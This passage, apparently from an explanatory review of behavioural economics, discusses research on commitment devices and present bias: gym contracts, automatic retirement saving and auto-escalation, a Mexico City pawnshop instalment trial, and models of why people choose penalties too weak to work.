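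Other explanations fit less well. Members who expected to come often thought themselves more likely to succeed under the "more" contract and less likely under the "fewer" contract, which they wouldn't have if they had simply misread "fewer" as "more". Carelessness also seems unlikely, since 95 percent of the sample answered two arithmetic questions correctly, and leaving out people who failed the attention checks barely changed the results. Members who expected to exceed the "fewer" target by several visits were almost as likely to accept that contract as those who expected to stay below it, so acceptance wasn't limited to people who expected to meet the target anyway.

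Just over half of the members who accepted a contract to exercise more turned down one to exercise less, and some of them may have fully understood their choice. But on a separate measure in the survey, this group did not place a higher value on help with exercising than other members did.

### Why better self-knowledge lowered take-up

For that measure, Carrera and colleagues asked members how often they would come if the gym paid them a set amount per visit, and how much that offer was worth to them. Someone who expects to come eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, she presumably also wants the added motivation to go. On average, members valued the payments at more than they expected to earn from them, by $1.78 for each extra visit the payments induced. So they were at least partly aware of a self-control problem and wanted help with it.

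Members also greatly overestimated how often they would come. Without payment, they expected to come 11.5 times in four weeks but came 7.2 times. To see what would happen if people knew themselves better, the researchers showed a random half of members a graph of their past visits. This had no effect on the first group of recruits. For later groups, the researchers also asked members to estimate their past average from the graph and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week.

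The stronger version made members' forecasts more realistic and raised the value they placed on being pushed to exercise. But it lowered take-up of the contracts to exercise more from 52 percent to 44 percent.

Self-knowledge can reduce demand for a contract when the penalty is too small to change behavior. The simplest account of commitment predicts the opposite, because a naive person sees no need for a contract, but it assumes that the contract works. Suppose that a person with β = 0.6 again faces the task that costs 6 now and brings 8 later, with a later penalty of only 1 for skipping it. If she believes that her β is 0.7, she expects to skip the task without a contract, since 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4. With the contract, skipping would feel like a loss of 0.7, so she expects to do the task and signs. If she then learns that her β is 0.6, she realizes that doing the task will feel like a loss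 of 1.2 and skipping it like a loss of only 0.6. She would skip it and pay the penalty, so she is better off refusing the contract. At the gym, illness and busy weeks made failure even more likely, and members who had just seen their own records were less confident of reaching the target.

Carrera and colleagues estimated an average β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84 from members' forecasts, their visits and the value they put on payments. Members were aware of only about a third of their bias (0.16 out of 0.45). The stronger information lowered β̂ from 0.86 to 0.78 and left the estimate of β unchanged at 0.54. This supports the researchers' interpretation, since the information should have changed members' beliefs about their bias but not the bias itself.

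Carrera and colleagues extended Laibson's argument to a wide range of assumptions about how the burden of a task varies. In one of their examples, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more should want any commitment if, at least one time in five, the task isn't worth doing. The average gym member's estimated β̂ was above this level, and the average member could easily have had that many days when going wasn't worthwhile. The theory therefore implies that many members should have refused, which makes the high take-up in the experiment as much of a puzzle as the small market outside it. Mistakes plausibly explain both, because people who slightly misjudge a free offer will accept it in an experiment, while a shop sells commitments only to people who look for them and pay for them.

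### What the contracts cost the people who accepted them

The contract to come 12 times made people exercise more, which most researchers would count as a success. The researchers assigned it at random to some of the later recruits. Among those who had wanted it, attendance rose by 3.5 visits, and about 65 percent reached the target, compared with 22 percent of similar members without the contract.

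But 35 percent missed the target and lost $80 that they could have had with no conditions. Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits left people worse off by an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 respectively. These estimates treat the person's long-run view of exercise as correct, which should favour a contract that gets people to the gym.

The loss came from the forfeits. For each member offered the 12-visit contract, including those who refused it, the extra exercise was worth $10.88 in better health and cost $9.68 in time and effort. That is a gain of about $1.20, but subtracting the forfeited payments leaves a loss of $9.23. If somebody else makes good use of that money, society as a whole comes out slightly ahead, but the person who signed does not. The true loss may be larger, because only 26 percent of signers miss the target in the researchers'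 model.

The contracts also made people exercise at the wrong times. With four weeks to reach a target, present-biased members put off their visits and then had to fit them in at the end, on busy days as well as quiet ones. Carrera and colleagues calculate that paying every member $1.90 per visit would have raised attendance by the same amount and produced a net benefit of $4.39 per member, more than three times that of the contract. The payment would give the same incentive every day, and to every member rather than only the half who signed. Those who signed were only slightly more present-biased than average, with an estimated β of 0.50 compared with 0.55.

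### Whether the people who sign are the people who need it

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger found an even worse match between need and demand in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*. About a third of the people in their food-delivery experiment accepted a restriction on their later choices. Those whose choices were inconsistent over time were less likely to accept, and the study left most of the demand unexplained. Anett John also found a negative link between need and demand in a study of savings contracts.

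This has two possible explanations. People with severe self-control problems may be the least aware of them, as the theory of naivety suggests. Or self-disciplined people may accept because they have little to lose, since a rule that requires eating well hardly affects someone who would do so anyway. Carrera and colleagues prefer the second explanation and mention a similar pattern among the Indian data-entry workers, who mostly chose targets they would have met anyway. Under either explanation, a voluntary offer does little for the people who need it most.

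This weakens the argument from the earlier field experiments that people who sign also show other evidence of a self-control problem. The link looks especially weak in SEED. It held for women when interviewers asked about money but, as Carrera and colleagues note, not when they asked about rice or ice cream. The link among the data-entry workers is stronger, but Carrera and colleagues point out that it appeared only after the workers had faced the choice repeatedly, which suggests that some of their first choices were mistakes.

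### How far one gym can generalise

Supporters of commitment devices can fairly reply that this was one gym and one form of contract. Carrera and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that higher stakes might lead people to choose more carefully. A target that pays nothing for 11 visits and the full amount for 12 is harsh, and a contract with smaller penalties for each missed visit might have done less damage. Gym members are also unusual because they already exercise about seven times a month.

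Supporters can also object to the experiment's design. There was less than a 1 percent chance that any of a member's choices about the contracts would take effect, because the survey was designed to test the payments per visit. Members were told that smaller payments were more likely to be selected, but not the exact odds. A member who suspected that her answer would make no difference had little reason to think about it for long. A smoker in CARES who handed over his savings, or a typist who signed up for a day's work at possibly half pay, knew that the choice was real. Those smokers and typists may well have made fewer mistakes, although Carrera and colleagues point out that their own participants were probably better with numbers than people in those studies.

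Given these objections, nobody should assume that other contracts cause a loss of $18.69, or any loss at all. The objections give less support to the older view that accepting a contract proves self-knowledge. In the gym, about half the members accepted a contract and exercised more because of it, as supporters would hope, yet many of the choices made no sense. Researchers could check for this elsewhere by also offering the opposite contract. Of the 33 studies in the published table, only 17 mention confusion, social pressure or similar influences on take-up, and only 8 discuss them in depth.

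Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, planned a broader test. In the more than 50 studies they reviewed, take-up tended to be highest when researchers asked people to rank their options, lower when people chose directly, and lowest when people had to put a money value on each option. The studies also tested different people, so this comparison can't show that the method caused the gap. Suchy and Toussaert would therefore ask the same people in all three ways, twice, about seven versions of a meal-ordering website that offered different kinds of food. Half the participants would then order five meals from one of the versions. If the answers agree across methods and over time, the gym result will look more like a peculiarity of that experiment. In August 2025, Suchy and Toussaert still described the study as a proposal in its registry entry.

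## The case for letting employers, lenders or the law set the commitment

If the people who most need a commitment are the least likely to accept one, improving the offer won't help them much. Some economists therefore think employers, lenders or legislatures should set the commitment for these people.

Outsiders may judge a person's self-control better than the person does. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) cites an online experiment in which the economist Anastassia Fedyk gave people work to do and estimated their average β at 0.82. Participants' beliefs about one another implied a β of 0.87, close to the estimate, but their beliefs about themselves implied 1.03, which means no present bias.

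An outsider who sets a commitment can leave the person more or less freedom. An employer can raise its staff's saving rates and let anyone opt out, a pawnbroker can offer only one repayment schedule, and a law can stop people from spending their pensions before they retire. Most of the research is on commitments that leave people more freedom, and it began with a plan that employees had to opt into.

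### Save More Tomorrow

The plan in Thaler and Benartzi's *Save More Tomorrow* (2004) is aimed at employees who think they should save more but never get round to it. They agree in advance to save part of a future pay rise. This suits a present-biased person because both the sacrifice and the benefit are in the future when she decides, so saving more looks worthwhile. If it started today, it would look like a loss, as with the exercise session in the earlier example.

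The higher saving rate takes effect when the pay rise does. Benartzi and Thaler (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, explain this timing as a response to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. An employee who gets a rise of $120 a month and saves $80 of it still takes home $40 more, so she gives up part of a gain without seeing her take-home pay fall.

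Once she has joined, her saving rate goes up with each pay rise until it reaches a preset limit or she opts out. When a rise arrives, she may well want to spend all of it, but leaving the plan takes some effort, so the same procrastination that once kept her from saving now helps keep her in the plan.

At the first company to try Save More Tomorrow, 78 percent of employees offered the plan joined, and 80 percent of those who joined were still in it at their fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. Take-up was far higher than for SEED (28 percent) or CARES (11 percent), probably in part because joining risked so little.

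But employees chose whether to join, so the company had no randomly chosen comparison group. Some who joined would have saved more anyway as their pay grew, so the plan's effect could be much smaller than ten percentage points.

### From an offer to a default

Employers soon went further, and many American firms now enrol new staff automatically in a 401(k), a workplace retirement account that employees pay a share of their salary into. According to *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, about three-quarters of plans with automatic enrolment started people at just 3 percent of income. Many employees stayed at that rate for years, including some who would have picked a higher one if they had been made to choose. Benartzi and Thaler's remedy was auto-escalation, which typically raises the rate by one percentage point a year unless the employee opts out.

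When auto-escalation is the default, the employer decides and treats the employee's silence as consent. An employee who never reads the letter about it hasn't committed herself to anything. Supporters like the default because it also reaches people who would never have signed up.

In early research, Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler found that about 25 percent of employees took up auto-escalation when they had to ask for it, compared with about 85 percent when it was the default. The SECURE 2.0 Act of 2022 now requires most new American 401(k) plans to have both automatic enrolment and auto-escalation.

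*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in the 85 percent figure. In all but one of the plans, the data ended before the first increase was due, so they showed who had opted out by then but not who went on to save more.

### How a gain of 2.6 percent of income became 0.6

Choi and colleagues, several of whom had done the earlier research in favour of automatic saving, studied its effects over a longer period at nine American firms. Each firm had introduced automatic policies for everyone hired after a certain date. Four brought in automatic enrolment, two added auto-escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three introduced both together. The researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

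For each employee, they worked out what steady saving rate would have produced the same balance by the time she left, assuming investments earned 5 percent a year, so they could compare someone who stayed eight months with someone who stayed eight years. They then estimated the gain from the automatic policies several times, replacing one favourable assumption at a time with what employees had actually done. The table gives the results as a percentage of income. The last column is an average across the nine firms, calculated from the published averages for each group.

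| What the estimate includes | Automatic enrolment (4 firms) | Auto-escalation added (2 firms) | Both together (3 firms) | All nine firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year only, 85% accept escalation | 2.20 | 1.82 | 3.50 | 2.55 |
| Actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 | 2.20 |
| Saving over five years | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 | 1.77 |
| Employer money lost on leaving early | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 | 1.40 |
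| Cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The starting figure of about 2.6 percent assumes that people keep saving as they did in their first year, except that 85 percent of them accept yearly increases. It also assumes that they keep all of their employer's contributions and withdraw nothing.

Replacing the 85 percent with actual acceptance lowers the gain to 2.2 percent. Only 40 percent of employees still at the five firms with auto-escalation accepted the first increase. In a larger set of 21 plans, Choi and colleagues found average acceptance of 43 percent at the first date, 36 percent at the second and 29 percent at the third. These figures overstate employees' resistance a little, because some were already saving at or above the rate where the increases stop. Among those below that rate, acceptance was 54, 48 and 39 percent at the three dates.

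The estimated gain falls to 1.8 percent over five years, mainly because the comparison group also began to save more. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically tended to join later and then raise their contributions faster than those who had. At the firms with auto-escalation, most of the increases would have happened without it. An estimate based on the first year overstates the policy's benefit because it misses this later saving.

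The gain falls to 1.4 percent once the estimate includes money that employees forfeit by leaving. Employers often add to what their staff save, but staff keep this money only if they stay for some time. At four of the nine firms, anyone who left within three years lost all of it. Between 43 and 90 percent of new staff left within five years, depending on the firm.

Cash withdrawals reduce the gain from 1.4 percent to 0.6 percent. People who leave a job can move their 401(k) into another retirement account or take the money, usually paying tax and a penalty. They took 42 percent of balances in cash. If everyone had withdrawn at that rate, the gain would have fallen only to about 0.8 percent. It fell further because automatic policies created many small accounts, which were usually cashed out when people changed jobs. Employers could close accounts under $1,000 and send the employee a cheque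 without asking. More than 90 percent of the money in those accounts was paid out in cash, compared with 11 to 16 percent in accounts of $20,000 or more.

Withdrawals account for about two-fifths of the total fall, more than any other adjustment. For someone earning $50,000, the adjustments together reduce the estimated gain from about $1,300 a year to $300. Auto-escalation did worst, raising saving by only 0.2 percent of income when added to automatic enrolment (the August 2024 version of the paper, still cited, gave 0.3). This is partly because employees who change jobs usually go back to the new plan's starting rate, so few stay long enough to reach the higher rates.

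Nine firms are a small sample, and the gain ranged from almost nothing at one to 1.4 percent of income at another. The firms didn't assign the policies at random, although the researchers adjusted for differences in pay, age and sex between the two groups of hires. The researchers also had to assume that employees who left would join a firm with the same kind of plan and behave there as they had before.

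The low acceptance of auto-escalation may not be typical either. At firms whose plans the investment company Vanguard runs, acceptance was 63 percent after both one and two years, and 60 percent after three. When Choi and colleagues used these rates in their estimates, the gain rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent of income at the firms that added only auto-escalation, and from 0.8 to 1.1 percent at those that introduced both policies. This calculation is generous because it assumes that none of the additional people who accept would have raised their saving on their own. Even so, the average gain across the nine firms would be only about 0.8 percent of income.

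### What defenders of automatic saving reply

Nobody in this debate argues that the effect is zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman called what remained "still impressive" in his blog post *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), while his correspondent Jonathan Falk thought it mattered a good deal that the earlier estimates had been four times too high. Choi and colleagues think the policies are probably worthwhile because they cost so little.

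Munnell, in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?*, argues that the new estimate makes automatic saving look less useful than it is, because a few thousand dollars can greatly help someone between jobs even though it no longer counts as retirement saving. This is a fair point, especially for people with no other savings. But someone who wants an emergency fund would do better with an ordinary savings account, which has no tax penalty for withdrawals.

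In InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*, Nevin Adams, a former official of an American retirement-industry association, says that automatic plans have done very well at getting people to save and that the trouble comes when they change employers. Job changes explain the withdrawals and the forfeited employer money, but not why fewer than half of employees accepted the first increase while still in the job, or why the comparison group caught up.

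The best defence of automatic enrolment is that it reaches people who would otherwise have saved nothing. It does little for those who would have saved anyway, and may even hold some of them at a low rate. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, it reduced the share of employees with no retirement saving by 25 percentage points before counting forfeits and withdrawals, and by 12 points after counting them. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) likewise finds that the average gain is modest after three years but that savings become much less unequal. The policy is aimed at people who won't commit themselves, and an average across all employees understates how much it helps them.

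However, Munnell cites a large British study in which people offset about 20 percent of the extra pension saving by taking on more unsecured debt. The 0.6 percent estimate doesn't account for such borrowing.

Choi and colleagues argue that the present bias that makes people slow to opt out of saving also leads them to spend the money when a job change gives them access to it. To increase saving much further than defaults do, they suggest making old accounts harder to empty, carrying an employee's saving rate over to her next job, or requiring people to save. Compulsion seems to have a larger effect. A Danish study they cite found that people offset only about 30 percent of an increase in compulsory pension saving by saving less elsewhere or borrowing more.

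### A pawnshop trial that imposed what borrowers refused

A trial in Mexico City gave some borrowers no choice about how to repay. Employees can opt out of automatic saving, so the trial comes closer to showing what happens when people have no way out. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, by DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, describes the trial, which covered about 4,500 customers at six branches of a pawn lender.

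A borrower hands over something valuable, usually gold, and gets a loan of about 70 percent of its value. A typical loan lasts three months at 7 percent interest a month. She can repay at any time during the loan, but if she hasn't repaid in full by the end, the lender keeps the gold and whatever she has already paid. Borrowers lose their gold on 44 percent of loans. Of those who lose it, 29 percent had paid something towards getting it back. Yet when the researchers asked borrowers how likely they were to recover their gold, the average answer was 92 percent.

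The alternative contract split repayment into three monthly instalments. A borrower who missed one owed a fee of 2 percent of that instalment, which the lender could collect only if she eventually repaid the loan. The fee was far smaller than the loss of the gold, which every borrower already risked, but it could apply as early as the end of the first month, when there was still time to catch up.

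The researchers randomly divided borrowers into three groups. One got the usual flexible contract, another had to take the instalment contract, and the third could choose between them. Requiring instalments reduced the share of borrowers who lost their gold by 7.7 percentage points, or 17.5 percent, and cut the average cost of borrowing by 19 percent. Borrowers who still failed to repay also lost less, because they had paid in less before giving up. Only 11 percent of borrowers who had the choice picked instalments.

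If instalments helped only that 11 percent, there would be no reason to impose them on everyone else. To find out, the researchers had to know how the contract affected people who would have refused it, even though nobody had asked the borrowers in the compulsory group what they wanted. The group with a choice solves this problem. Because the researchers assigned borrowers at random, about 11 percent of the compulsory group would also have chosen instalments. These people had the same contract in both groups, so any difference between the groups must come from the other 89 percent:

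average with compulsory instalments − average with a choice = 0.89 × effect on refusers

Refusers saved an estimated 192 pesos each, or 6.8 percent of the loan. On this formula, that corresponds to a gap of about 171 pesos between the two groups, since 0.89 × 192 is roughly 171. A similar comparison gives the effect on people who wanted instalments:

average with a choice − average with the flexible contract = 0.11 × effect on choosers

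Both calculations assume that a contract has the same effect whether the borrower chose it or had it imposed. The estimates will be wrong if people resent an imposed schedule or try harder to keep one they picked.

The trial is also much more informative about refusers than about choosers, and the result for refusers is the one that matters for the case for compulsion. Estimating the effect on choosers requires dividing the gap by 0.11, which multiplies any error in it by about nine. The researchers found no evidence that choosers saved more than refusers, but with so few choosers they could have missed a sizeable difference.

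Even with an average saving of 192 pesos, many borrowers could have lost money. DiTraglia and colleagues say that instalments lowered costs for nearly all borrowers, but they rely on a statistical model that predicts each person's gain from the gains of similar people. The model predicted higher costs for only about 1 percent of borrowers. A more cautious method, without such predictions, shows only that at least 28 percent saved money, which is still well above the 11 percent who chose instalments.

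### Why borrowers turned down a cheaper loan

The instalment contract was still the better choice after DiTraglia and colleagues allowed for reasons borrowers might have had to refuse it beyond the cost of the loan. Paying monthly means more trips to the shop and finding cash sooner, so they accounted for travel and other uses of the cash, as well as the personal value of the gold. Impatience can't easily explain the refusals either, because a borrower would have to discount the future at more than 1,000 percent a year to prefer the flexible contract.

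DiTraglia and colleagues think overconfidence is the most likely reason, though they say they can't settle the cause. A borrower who is sure she will repay sees no benefit in a schedule that helps people repay, only the risk of late fees. She is the naive type in the present-bias model. The survey evidence only partly supports this explanation. Borrowers who were certain they would recover their gold responded differently to compulsory instalments, but neither certainty nor the survey's measure of present bias predicted who would refuse them.

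The same reasoning wouldn't justify restrictions on every kind of loan. DiTraglia and colleagues contrast their results with Allcott and others' study of American payday borrowers, who take small loans against their next wage. Those borrowers predicted their future borrowing to within 4 percentage points, and only 3 percent of the loans went unpaid. They wanted an incentive to borrow less, but it helped them less than they expected, and the researchers concluded that banning payday loans or tightening limits on their size probably wouldn't make people better off. The case for compulsion therefore depends on how badly borrowers misjudge themselves, not just on whether they are poor or interest is high.

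### Why employers bind people and pawnbrokers don't

Laibson argues that many private organisations already provide helpful structure without a law requiring it. Employers set deadlines and ask for progress reports, and universities give quizzes and ban laptops from lectures. He calls this private paternalism, meaning that a private organisation advances people's interests by restricting their freedom. People accept the restrictions when they join, although few would have asked for them.

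His model shows how a strict employer can make a worker better off. Suppose that effort e reduces a worker's welfare by e²/2 today and raises it by e later. When she plans ahead, her best level of effort is 1, which gives her a net gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the day, she gives the later benefit a weight of β = 0.6, so she compares 0.6 × e with e²/2 and chooses an effort of 0.6. Her net gain is then 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42. An employer who holds her to an effort of 1, and pays her for what she produces, makes her about a fifth better off.

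A naive worker won't see that a strict firm could make her better off, since she expects to work at full effort without being pushed. Laibson argues that people usually choose jobs by asking current staff or checking ratings, rather than by forecasting their own behaviour. If a strict firm's staff are better off, their reports will reflect it. The firm then has a reason to keep its deadlines but no reason to advertise them, which would explain why commitment is common even though little of it is sold.

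When people rely on their own forecasts, a firm can make more money by exploiting their mistakes. It offers excellent terms for the behaviour a customer expects of herself and poor terms for what she will actually do. Laibson thinks this is rare in employment, where people complain of working too hard rather than too little, but common in markets such as credit cards and health clubs. The pawn loan fits this pattern because it looks reasonable to someone who is 92 percent sure of repaying but becomes very expensive if she doesn't.

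The lender also earns more when she fails to repay. If it lends 70 pesos against gold worth 100, it makes 30 pesos, or 43 percent of the loan, by keeping the gold, compared with 22.5 percent in interest if she repays on the last day. DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that instalments reduced the lender's profit by 12 to 19 percent per borrower, even though those borrowers were 6 percentage points more likely to come back for another loan. No pawnshop in Mexico City offered such a contract outside the trial. The lender in the trial is a non-profit that gives its earnings to charity, so it had less to lose than its competitors.

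Reputation is less likely to correct this among pawnshops than among employers in Laibson's account. A woman who loses her ring can easily blame a bad month, and she can't compare her experience with that of customers at a pawnshop that uses instalments, because there isn't one.

This is a strong argument for having the law, rather than the lender, set the terms. But the trial covered only six branches with fixed prices, so it doesn't show what would happen if every pawnshop had to use instalments. Lenders that lost a fifth of their profit might charge more interest or lend less against the same gold, which would reduce borrowers' savings.

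### The objection that people should decide for themselves

The usual defence of defaults is that they leave people free. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replied to critics that such policies fully preserve human agency because anyone can still choose otherwise. The disappointing figures on auto-escalation support this defence, because if more than half of employees don't take the first increase, the default can't be holding many of them against their will.

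Employees can opt out, but Choukhmane estimates that people behave as if changing their saving rate cost them about $250. That is less than earlier estimates but still a lot for what may be a few minutes' work, and defaults depend on this reluctance. An employee may stay in because she approves of the plan or because she dreads the paperwork, and the employer can't tell which.

Sunstein's defence doesn't apply to a policy that removes the choice. In October 2024 Benartzi proposed replacing employer plans with retirement accounts that follow people from job to job, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Is It Time to End the 401(k)?* (2024). He cited Australia, among other countries, as a model. Adams (2024), in *Et Tu, Shlomo*, objected that the Australian system works as it does because employers must contribute a set share of pay, due to rise to 12 percent, and workers can't withdraw the money before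 retirement except in circumstances such as disability. He wrote that this might be good for retirement, but that people's finances change over their lives, often when they change jobs.

Adams's objection has some support in the theory of commitment. In Laibson's example of the one-hour chore, a person who knows her own bias perfectly may refuse a deadline because she values the chance to wait for a better day. A law would bind her along with the people who refuse out of overconfidence. Choi and colleagues cite theoretical work, some of it their own, which finds that if present bias varies enough from person to person, the best system still locks away a large part of people's wealth until they retire. In that model, people with mild bias lose some flexibility and people with severe bias gain a great deal. Whether that is fair is partly a moral question, since the people who lose flexibility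 aren't the ones who gain.

The pawnshop trial avoids some of this difficulty, because it found that the people who refused instalments would on average have paid less with them. But it measured money, and the researchers' adjustments may not capture the hardship of a borrower who goes short of food to meet a monthly payment, even if the loan costs less overall. Borrowers on compulsory instalments were more likely to use the lender again, which is mildly reassuring. This doesn't prove that they liked the contract, because more of them had got their gold back and so had something to pawn.

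A lender could also make instalments the default and let borrowers ask for the flexible contract instead. This might reach many more borrowers than the 11 percent who chose instalments, but the trial didn't test it. Experience with auto-escalation suggests that many would opt out, and a pawnshop that earns more from flexible loans would have an incentive to help them do so.

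## How often commitments hold, and why people choose penalties that are too weak

In seven of the twelve studies in the table below, at most half of the people who made a commitment kept it. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) collects all of these figures except the one for the 12-visit gym contract, which comes from Carrera and colleagues.

| Commitment | What counts as following through | Share who did | Cost of not doing so |
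|---|---|---|---|
| SEED account with a target amount | Reaching the target within a year | 10% | Savings stay locked |
| Gym membership | Going often enough to make it cheaper than paying per visit | Under 20% (monthly), under 25% (annual) | About $600 per membership |
| Commercial weight-loss bet | Winning the bet | 20% | Stake, $143 on average |
| Locked account in John's trial | Any deposit after the first | 21% | Savings stay locked |
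| CARES smoking contract | Passing the test at six months | 34% | All deposits |
| Prepaid doctor visits | Attending at least one | 34% | 90 to 135 rupees |
| Promise to save a tax refund | Depositing the refund when it came | 43% | $75 |
| Instalment account in John's trial | Completing the savings plan | 45% | 150 to 300 pesos |
| SEED account, all clients | Any deposit after the first | 50% | Savings stay locked |
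| Workplace gym pledge | Never going more than 14 days without a visit | 63% | Stake, $58 on average |
| Sobriety payments in Chennai | Passing the alcohol test | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |
| 12-visit gym contract | 12 visits in four weeks | About 65% | $80 |
| Data-entry contract | Reaching the day's target | 97% | Half the day's pay |
| Essay deadlines students set themselves | Handing essays in on time | 100% | 1% of the grade per day late |

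These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. SEED appears twice because its figure is 10 percent on one measure and 50 percent on another. The data-entry workers met 97 percent of their targets, but they had chosen cautious ones. The students who met all their essay deadlines presumably had to write the essays anyway.

A high rate of follow-through also doesn't prove that a commitment worked, because some people would have done the same without it. At the gym that Carrera and colleagues studied, for example, 22 percent of similar members reached the 12-visit target without a contract. John also lists a pair of experiments by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman in which people could set their own deadlines for paid work. With one task, 57 percent of those who had this option finished on time, compared with 46 percent of those who didn't. With three tasks, the option seemed to do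 harm, since 37 percent finished on time with it and 47 percent without. (These figures include people who set no deadline, so they don't belong in the table.)

### Paying in advance and staying away

The figures for gym memberships come from *Paying Not To Go To The Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's study of American gym-goers. Most members would have saved money by paying for each visit. This was true even of long-standing members, who had had time to notice how rarely they went and to cancel.

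A membership is a weak commitment because the member pays the same fee whether or not she exercises. It helps a little by making the next visit free. Some members may have joined for convenience, or because they misjudged how often they would go. Their low attendance shows that people overestimate how much they will exercise, but it is less clear that they were trying to bind themselves.

Prepayment did little better for patients in rural Punjab, India. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, studied commitment contracts for people with or at risk of high blood pressure. The sample was 1,725 adults (J-PAL, *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health in India*). The contracts were meant to get people to visit a weekly clinic in their own village three times in six months (trial registration: Bai, 2023, *Self-Control and Chronic Illness*). Other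 participants got discount coupons instead.

By John's count, about 14 percent of people accepted the contracts that offered no benefit beyond the commitment. Only about a third of those who paid for visits in advance went to even one. Take-up was high for some other versions of the contract, but the published article, also called *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health*, found no effect on visits to the doctor. Bai and colleagues fitted a model of present bias to the results and concluded that many patients were partly naive, meaning they knew they needed extra motivation but overestimated how much the contract would give them.

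### A pledge that three or four visits could satisfy

The workplace gym pledge required much less. *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) describes an experiment with 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. The researchers paid some of them $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to three visits a week, for four weeks. When the payments ended, they invited 346 of these employees to pledge not to go more than 14 days without a visit during the next eight weeks. Employees could stake any amount of their own money, which went to charity if they broke the pledge. Three or four well-spaced visits were enough to keep it.

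Twelve percent of the employees signed the pledge. Of those, 63 percent kept it and the rest lost their money. That success rate probably overstates the pledge's effect, because employees who had used the gym often before the experiment were at least as likely to sign as those who hadn't.

Still, the offer seems to have helped. While the pledges were in force, employees invited to make one were 9 percentage points more likely to visit the gym in a given week than employees who had received neither payments nor an invitation. Employees who had received only the payments were 3 points more likely to go than that same comparison group, although they had also received an email encouraging them to visit at least once a fortnight. Over the rest of the year, the group invited to pledge still went about 25 percent more often than the comparison group. In the published version, Royer and colleagues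 report detecting an effect several years later.

A difference of 6 points is large for a contract that 12 percent of people signed. If the invitation affected only the signers, it made each of them about 50 points more likely to visit in a given week. The pledge would have roughly that effect on someone who kept it exactly and would otherwise never have gone. But many signers were already regulars, and 37 percent broke the pledge. Some signers may have gone much more often than they promised, or the invitation may have encouraged people who turned it down. Chance may also have inflated the estimate.

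### How slight overconfidence makes a penalty useless

Employees in this experiment chose their own stakes, as did the smokers in CARES. John's theory explains why people may set their own penalty too low to work. Her model is about saving for a purchase, but the task with a burden of 6 on the day and a benefit of 8 later illustrates the same point.

Suppose that a person with β = 0.6 can name a penalty that she will pay on the day if she skips the task. Because she pays it at once, present bias doesn't shrink it. On the day, doing the task feels like a loss of 1.2 (0.6 × 8 − 6), so she will do it only if skipping costs at least that much. In general:

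smallest effective penalty = cost − β × benefit

A sophisticated person would choose a penalty of exactly 1.2. She would get no more done with a larger penalty, and she would lose more if something beyond her control kept her from the task.

Now take someone who has the same β but believes it is 0.7. She calculates that she needs a penalty of 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, so she chooses that and expects to do the task. When the day comes, doing it feels like a loss of 1.2 and skipping it feels like a loss of only 0.4, so she skips it and pays the penalty. She gets none of the benefit and is 0.4 worse off than she would have been without the contract.

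If she had known herself a little better and believed that her β was 0.61, she would have chosen a penalty of 1.12, which is still too small, and lost nearly three times as much. In this model, any overconfidence leads to a breach, partly because the task is all or nothing. John argues that if the penalty instead grew gradually with the size of the lapse, a partly naive person would still set it too low, but she would behave somewhat better than without it and would probably gain.

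The model also assumes that people are certain about their own β, which can't be quite right. Someone who knew she was unsure would want a margin of safety. John finds that people who are unsure but right on average would seldom sign, would choose large penalties when they did, and would rarely breach.

### Why people who know themselves may refuse

Even a sophisticated person may turn down the contract, because a penalty large enough to work may be too risky. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of an emergency that makes the task impossible but still triggers the penalty. The contract offers a 60 percent chance of a net benefit of 2, which is worth 1.2, in return for a 40 percent chance of incurring the penalty with no benefit. (When the person decides in advance, β shrinks the benefit and the penalty equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.) The contract is worth signing only if the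 penalty is below 3.

The next table applies this to four people who all have a severe bias, β = 0.2, but hold different beliefs about it.

| Believed bias (β̂) | Penalty she thinks she needs | Expected loss from emergencies | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 1.76 | Refuses | Loses nothing |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 | Signs | Breaches and loses 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Signs | Breaches and loses 0.4 |
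| 0.8 | None | None | Refuses | Loses nothing |

None of the four does the task. The sophisticated person refuses because she would expect to lose 1.76 for a gain of 1.2. The person who believes her β is 0.8 refuses because she expects to do the task without help. The two in between sign because they know they have a problem but think a modest penalty will solve it. So among people who realise they need help, those who understand their bias best are the least likely to sign.

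A minimum penalty could help some of these people and hurt others. The person with β = 0.6 who believes it is 0.7 would still sign if the minimum were 1.5, and would then do the task. If the minimum were 1, the penalty would still be too weak, and her loss would rise from 0.4 to 1.

### An account that let savers choose their own penalty

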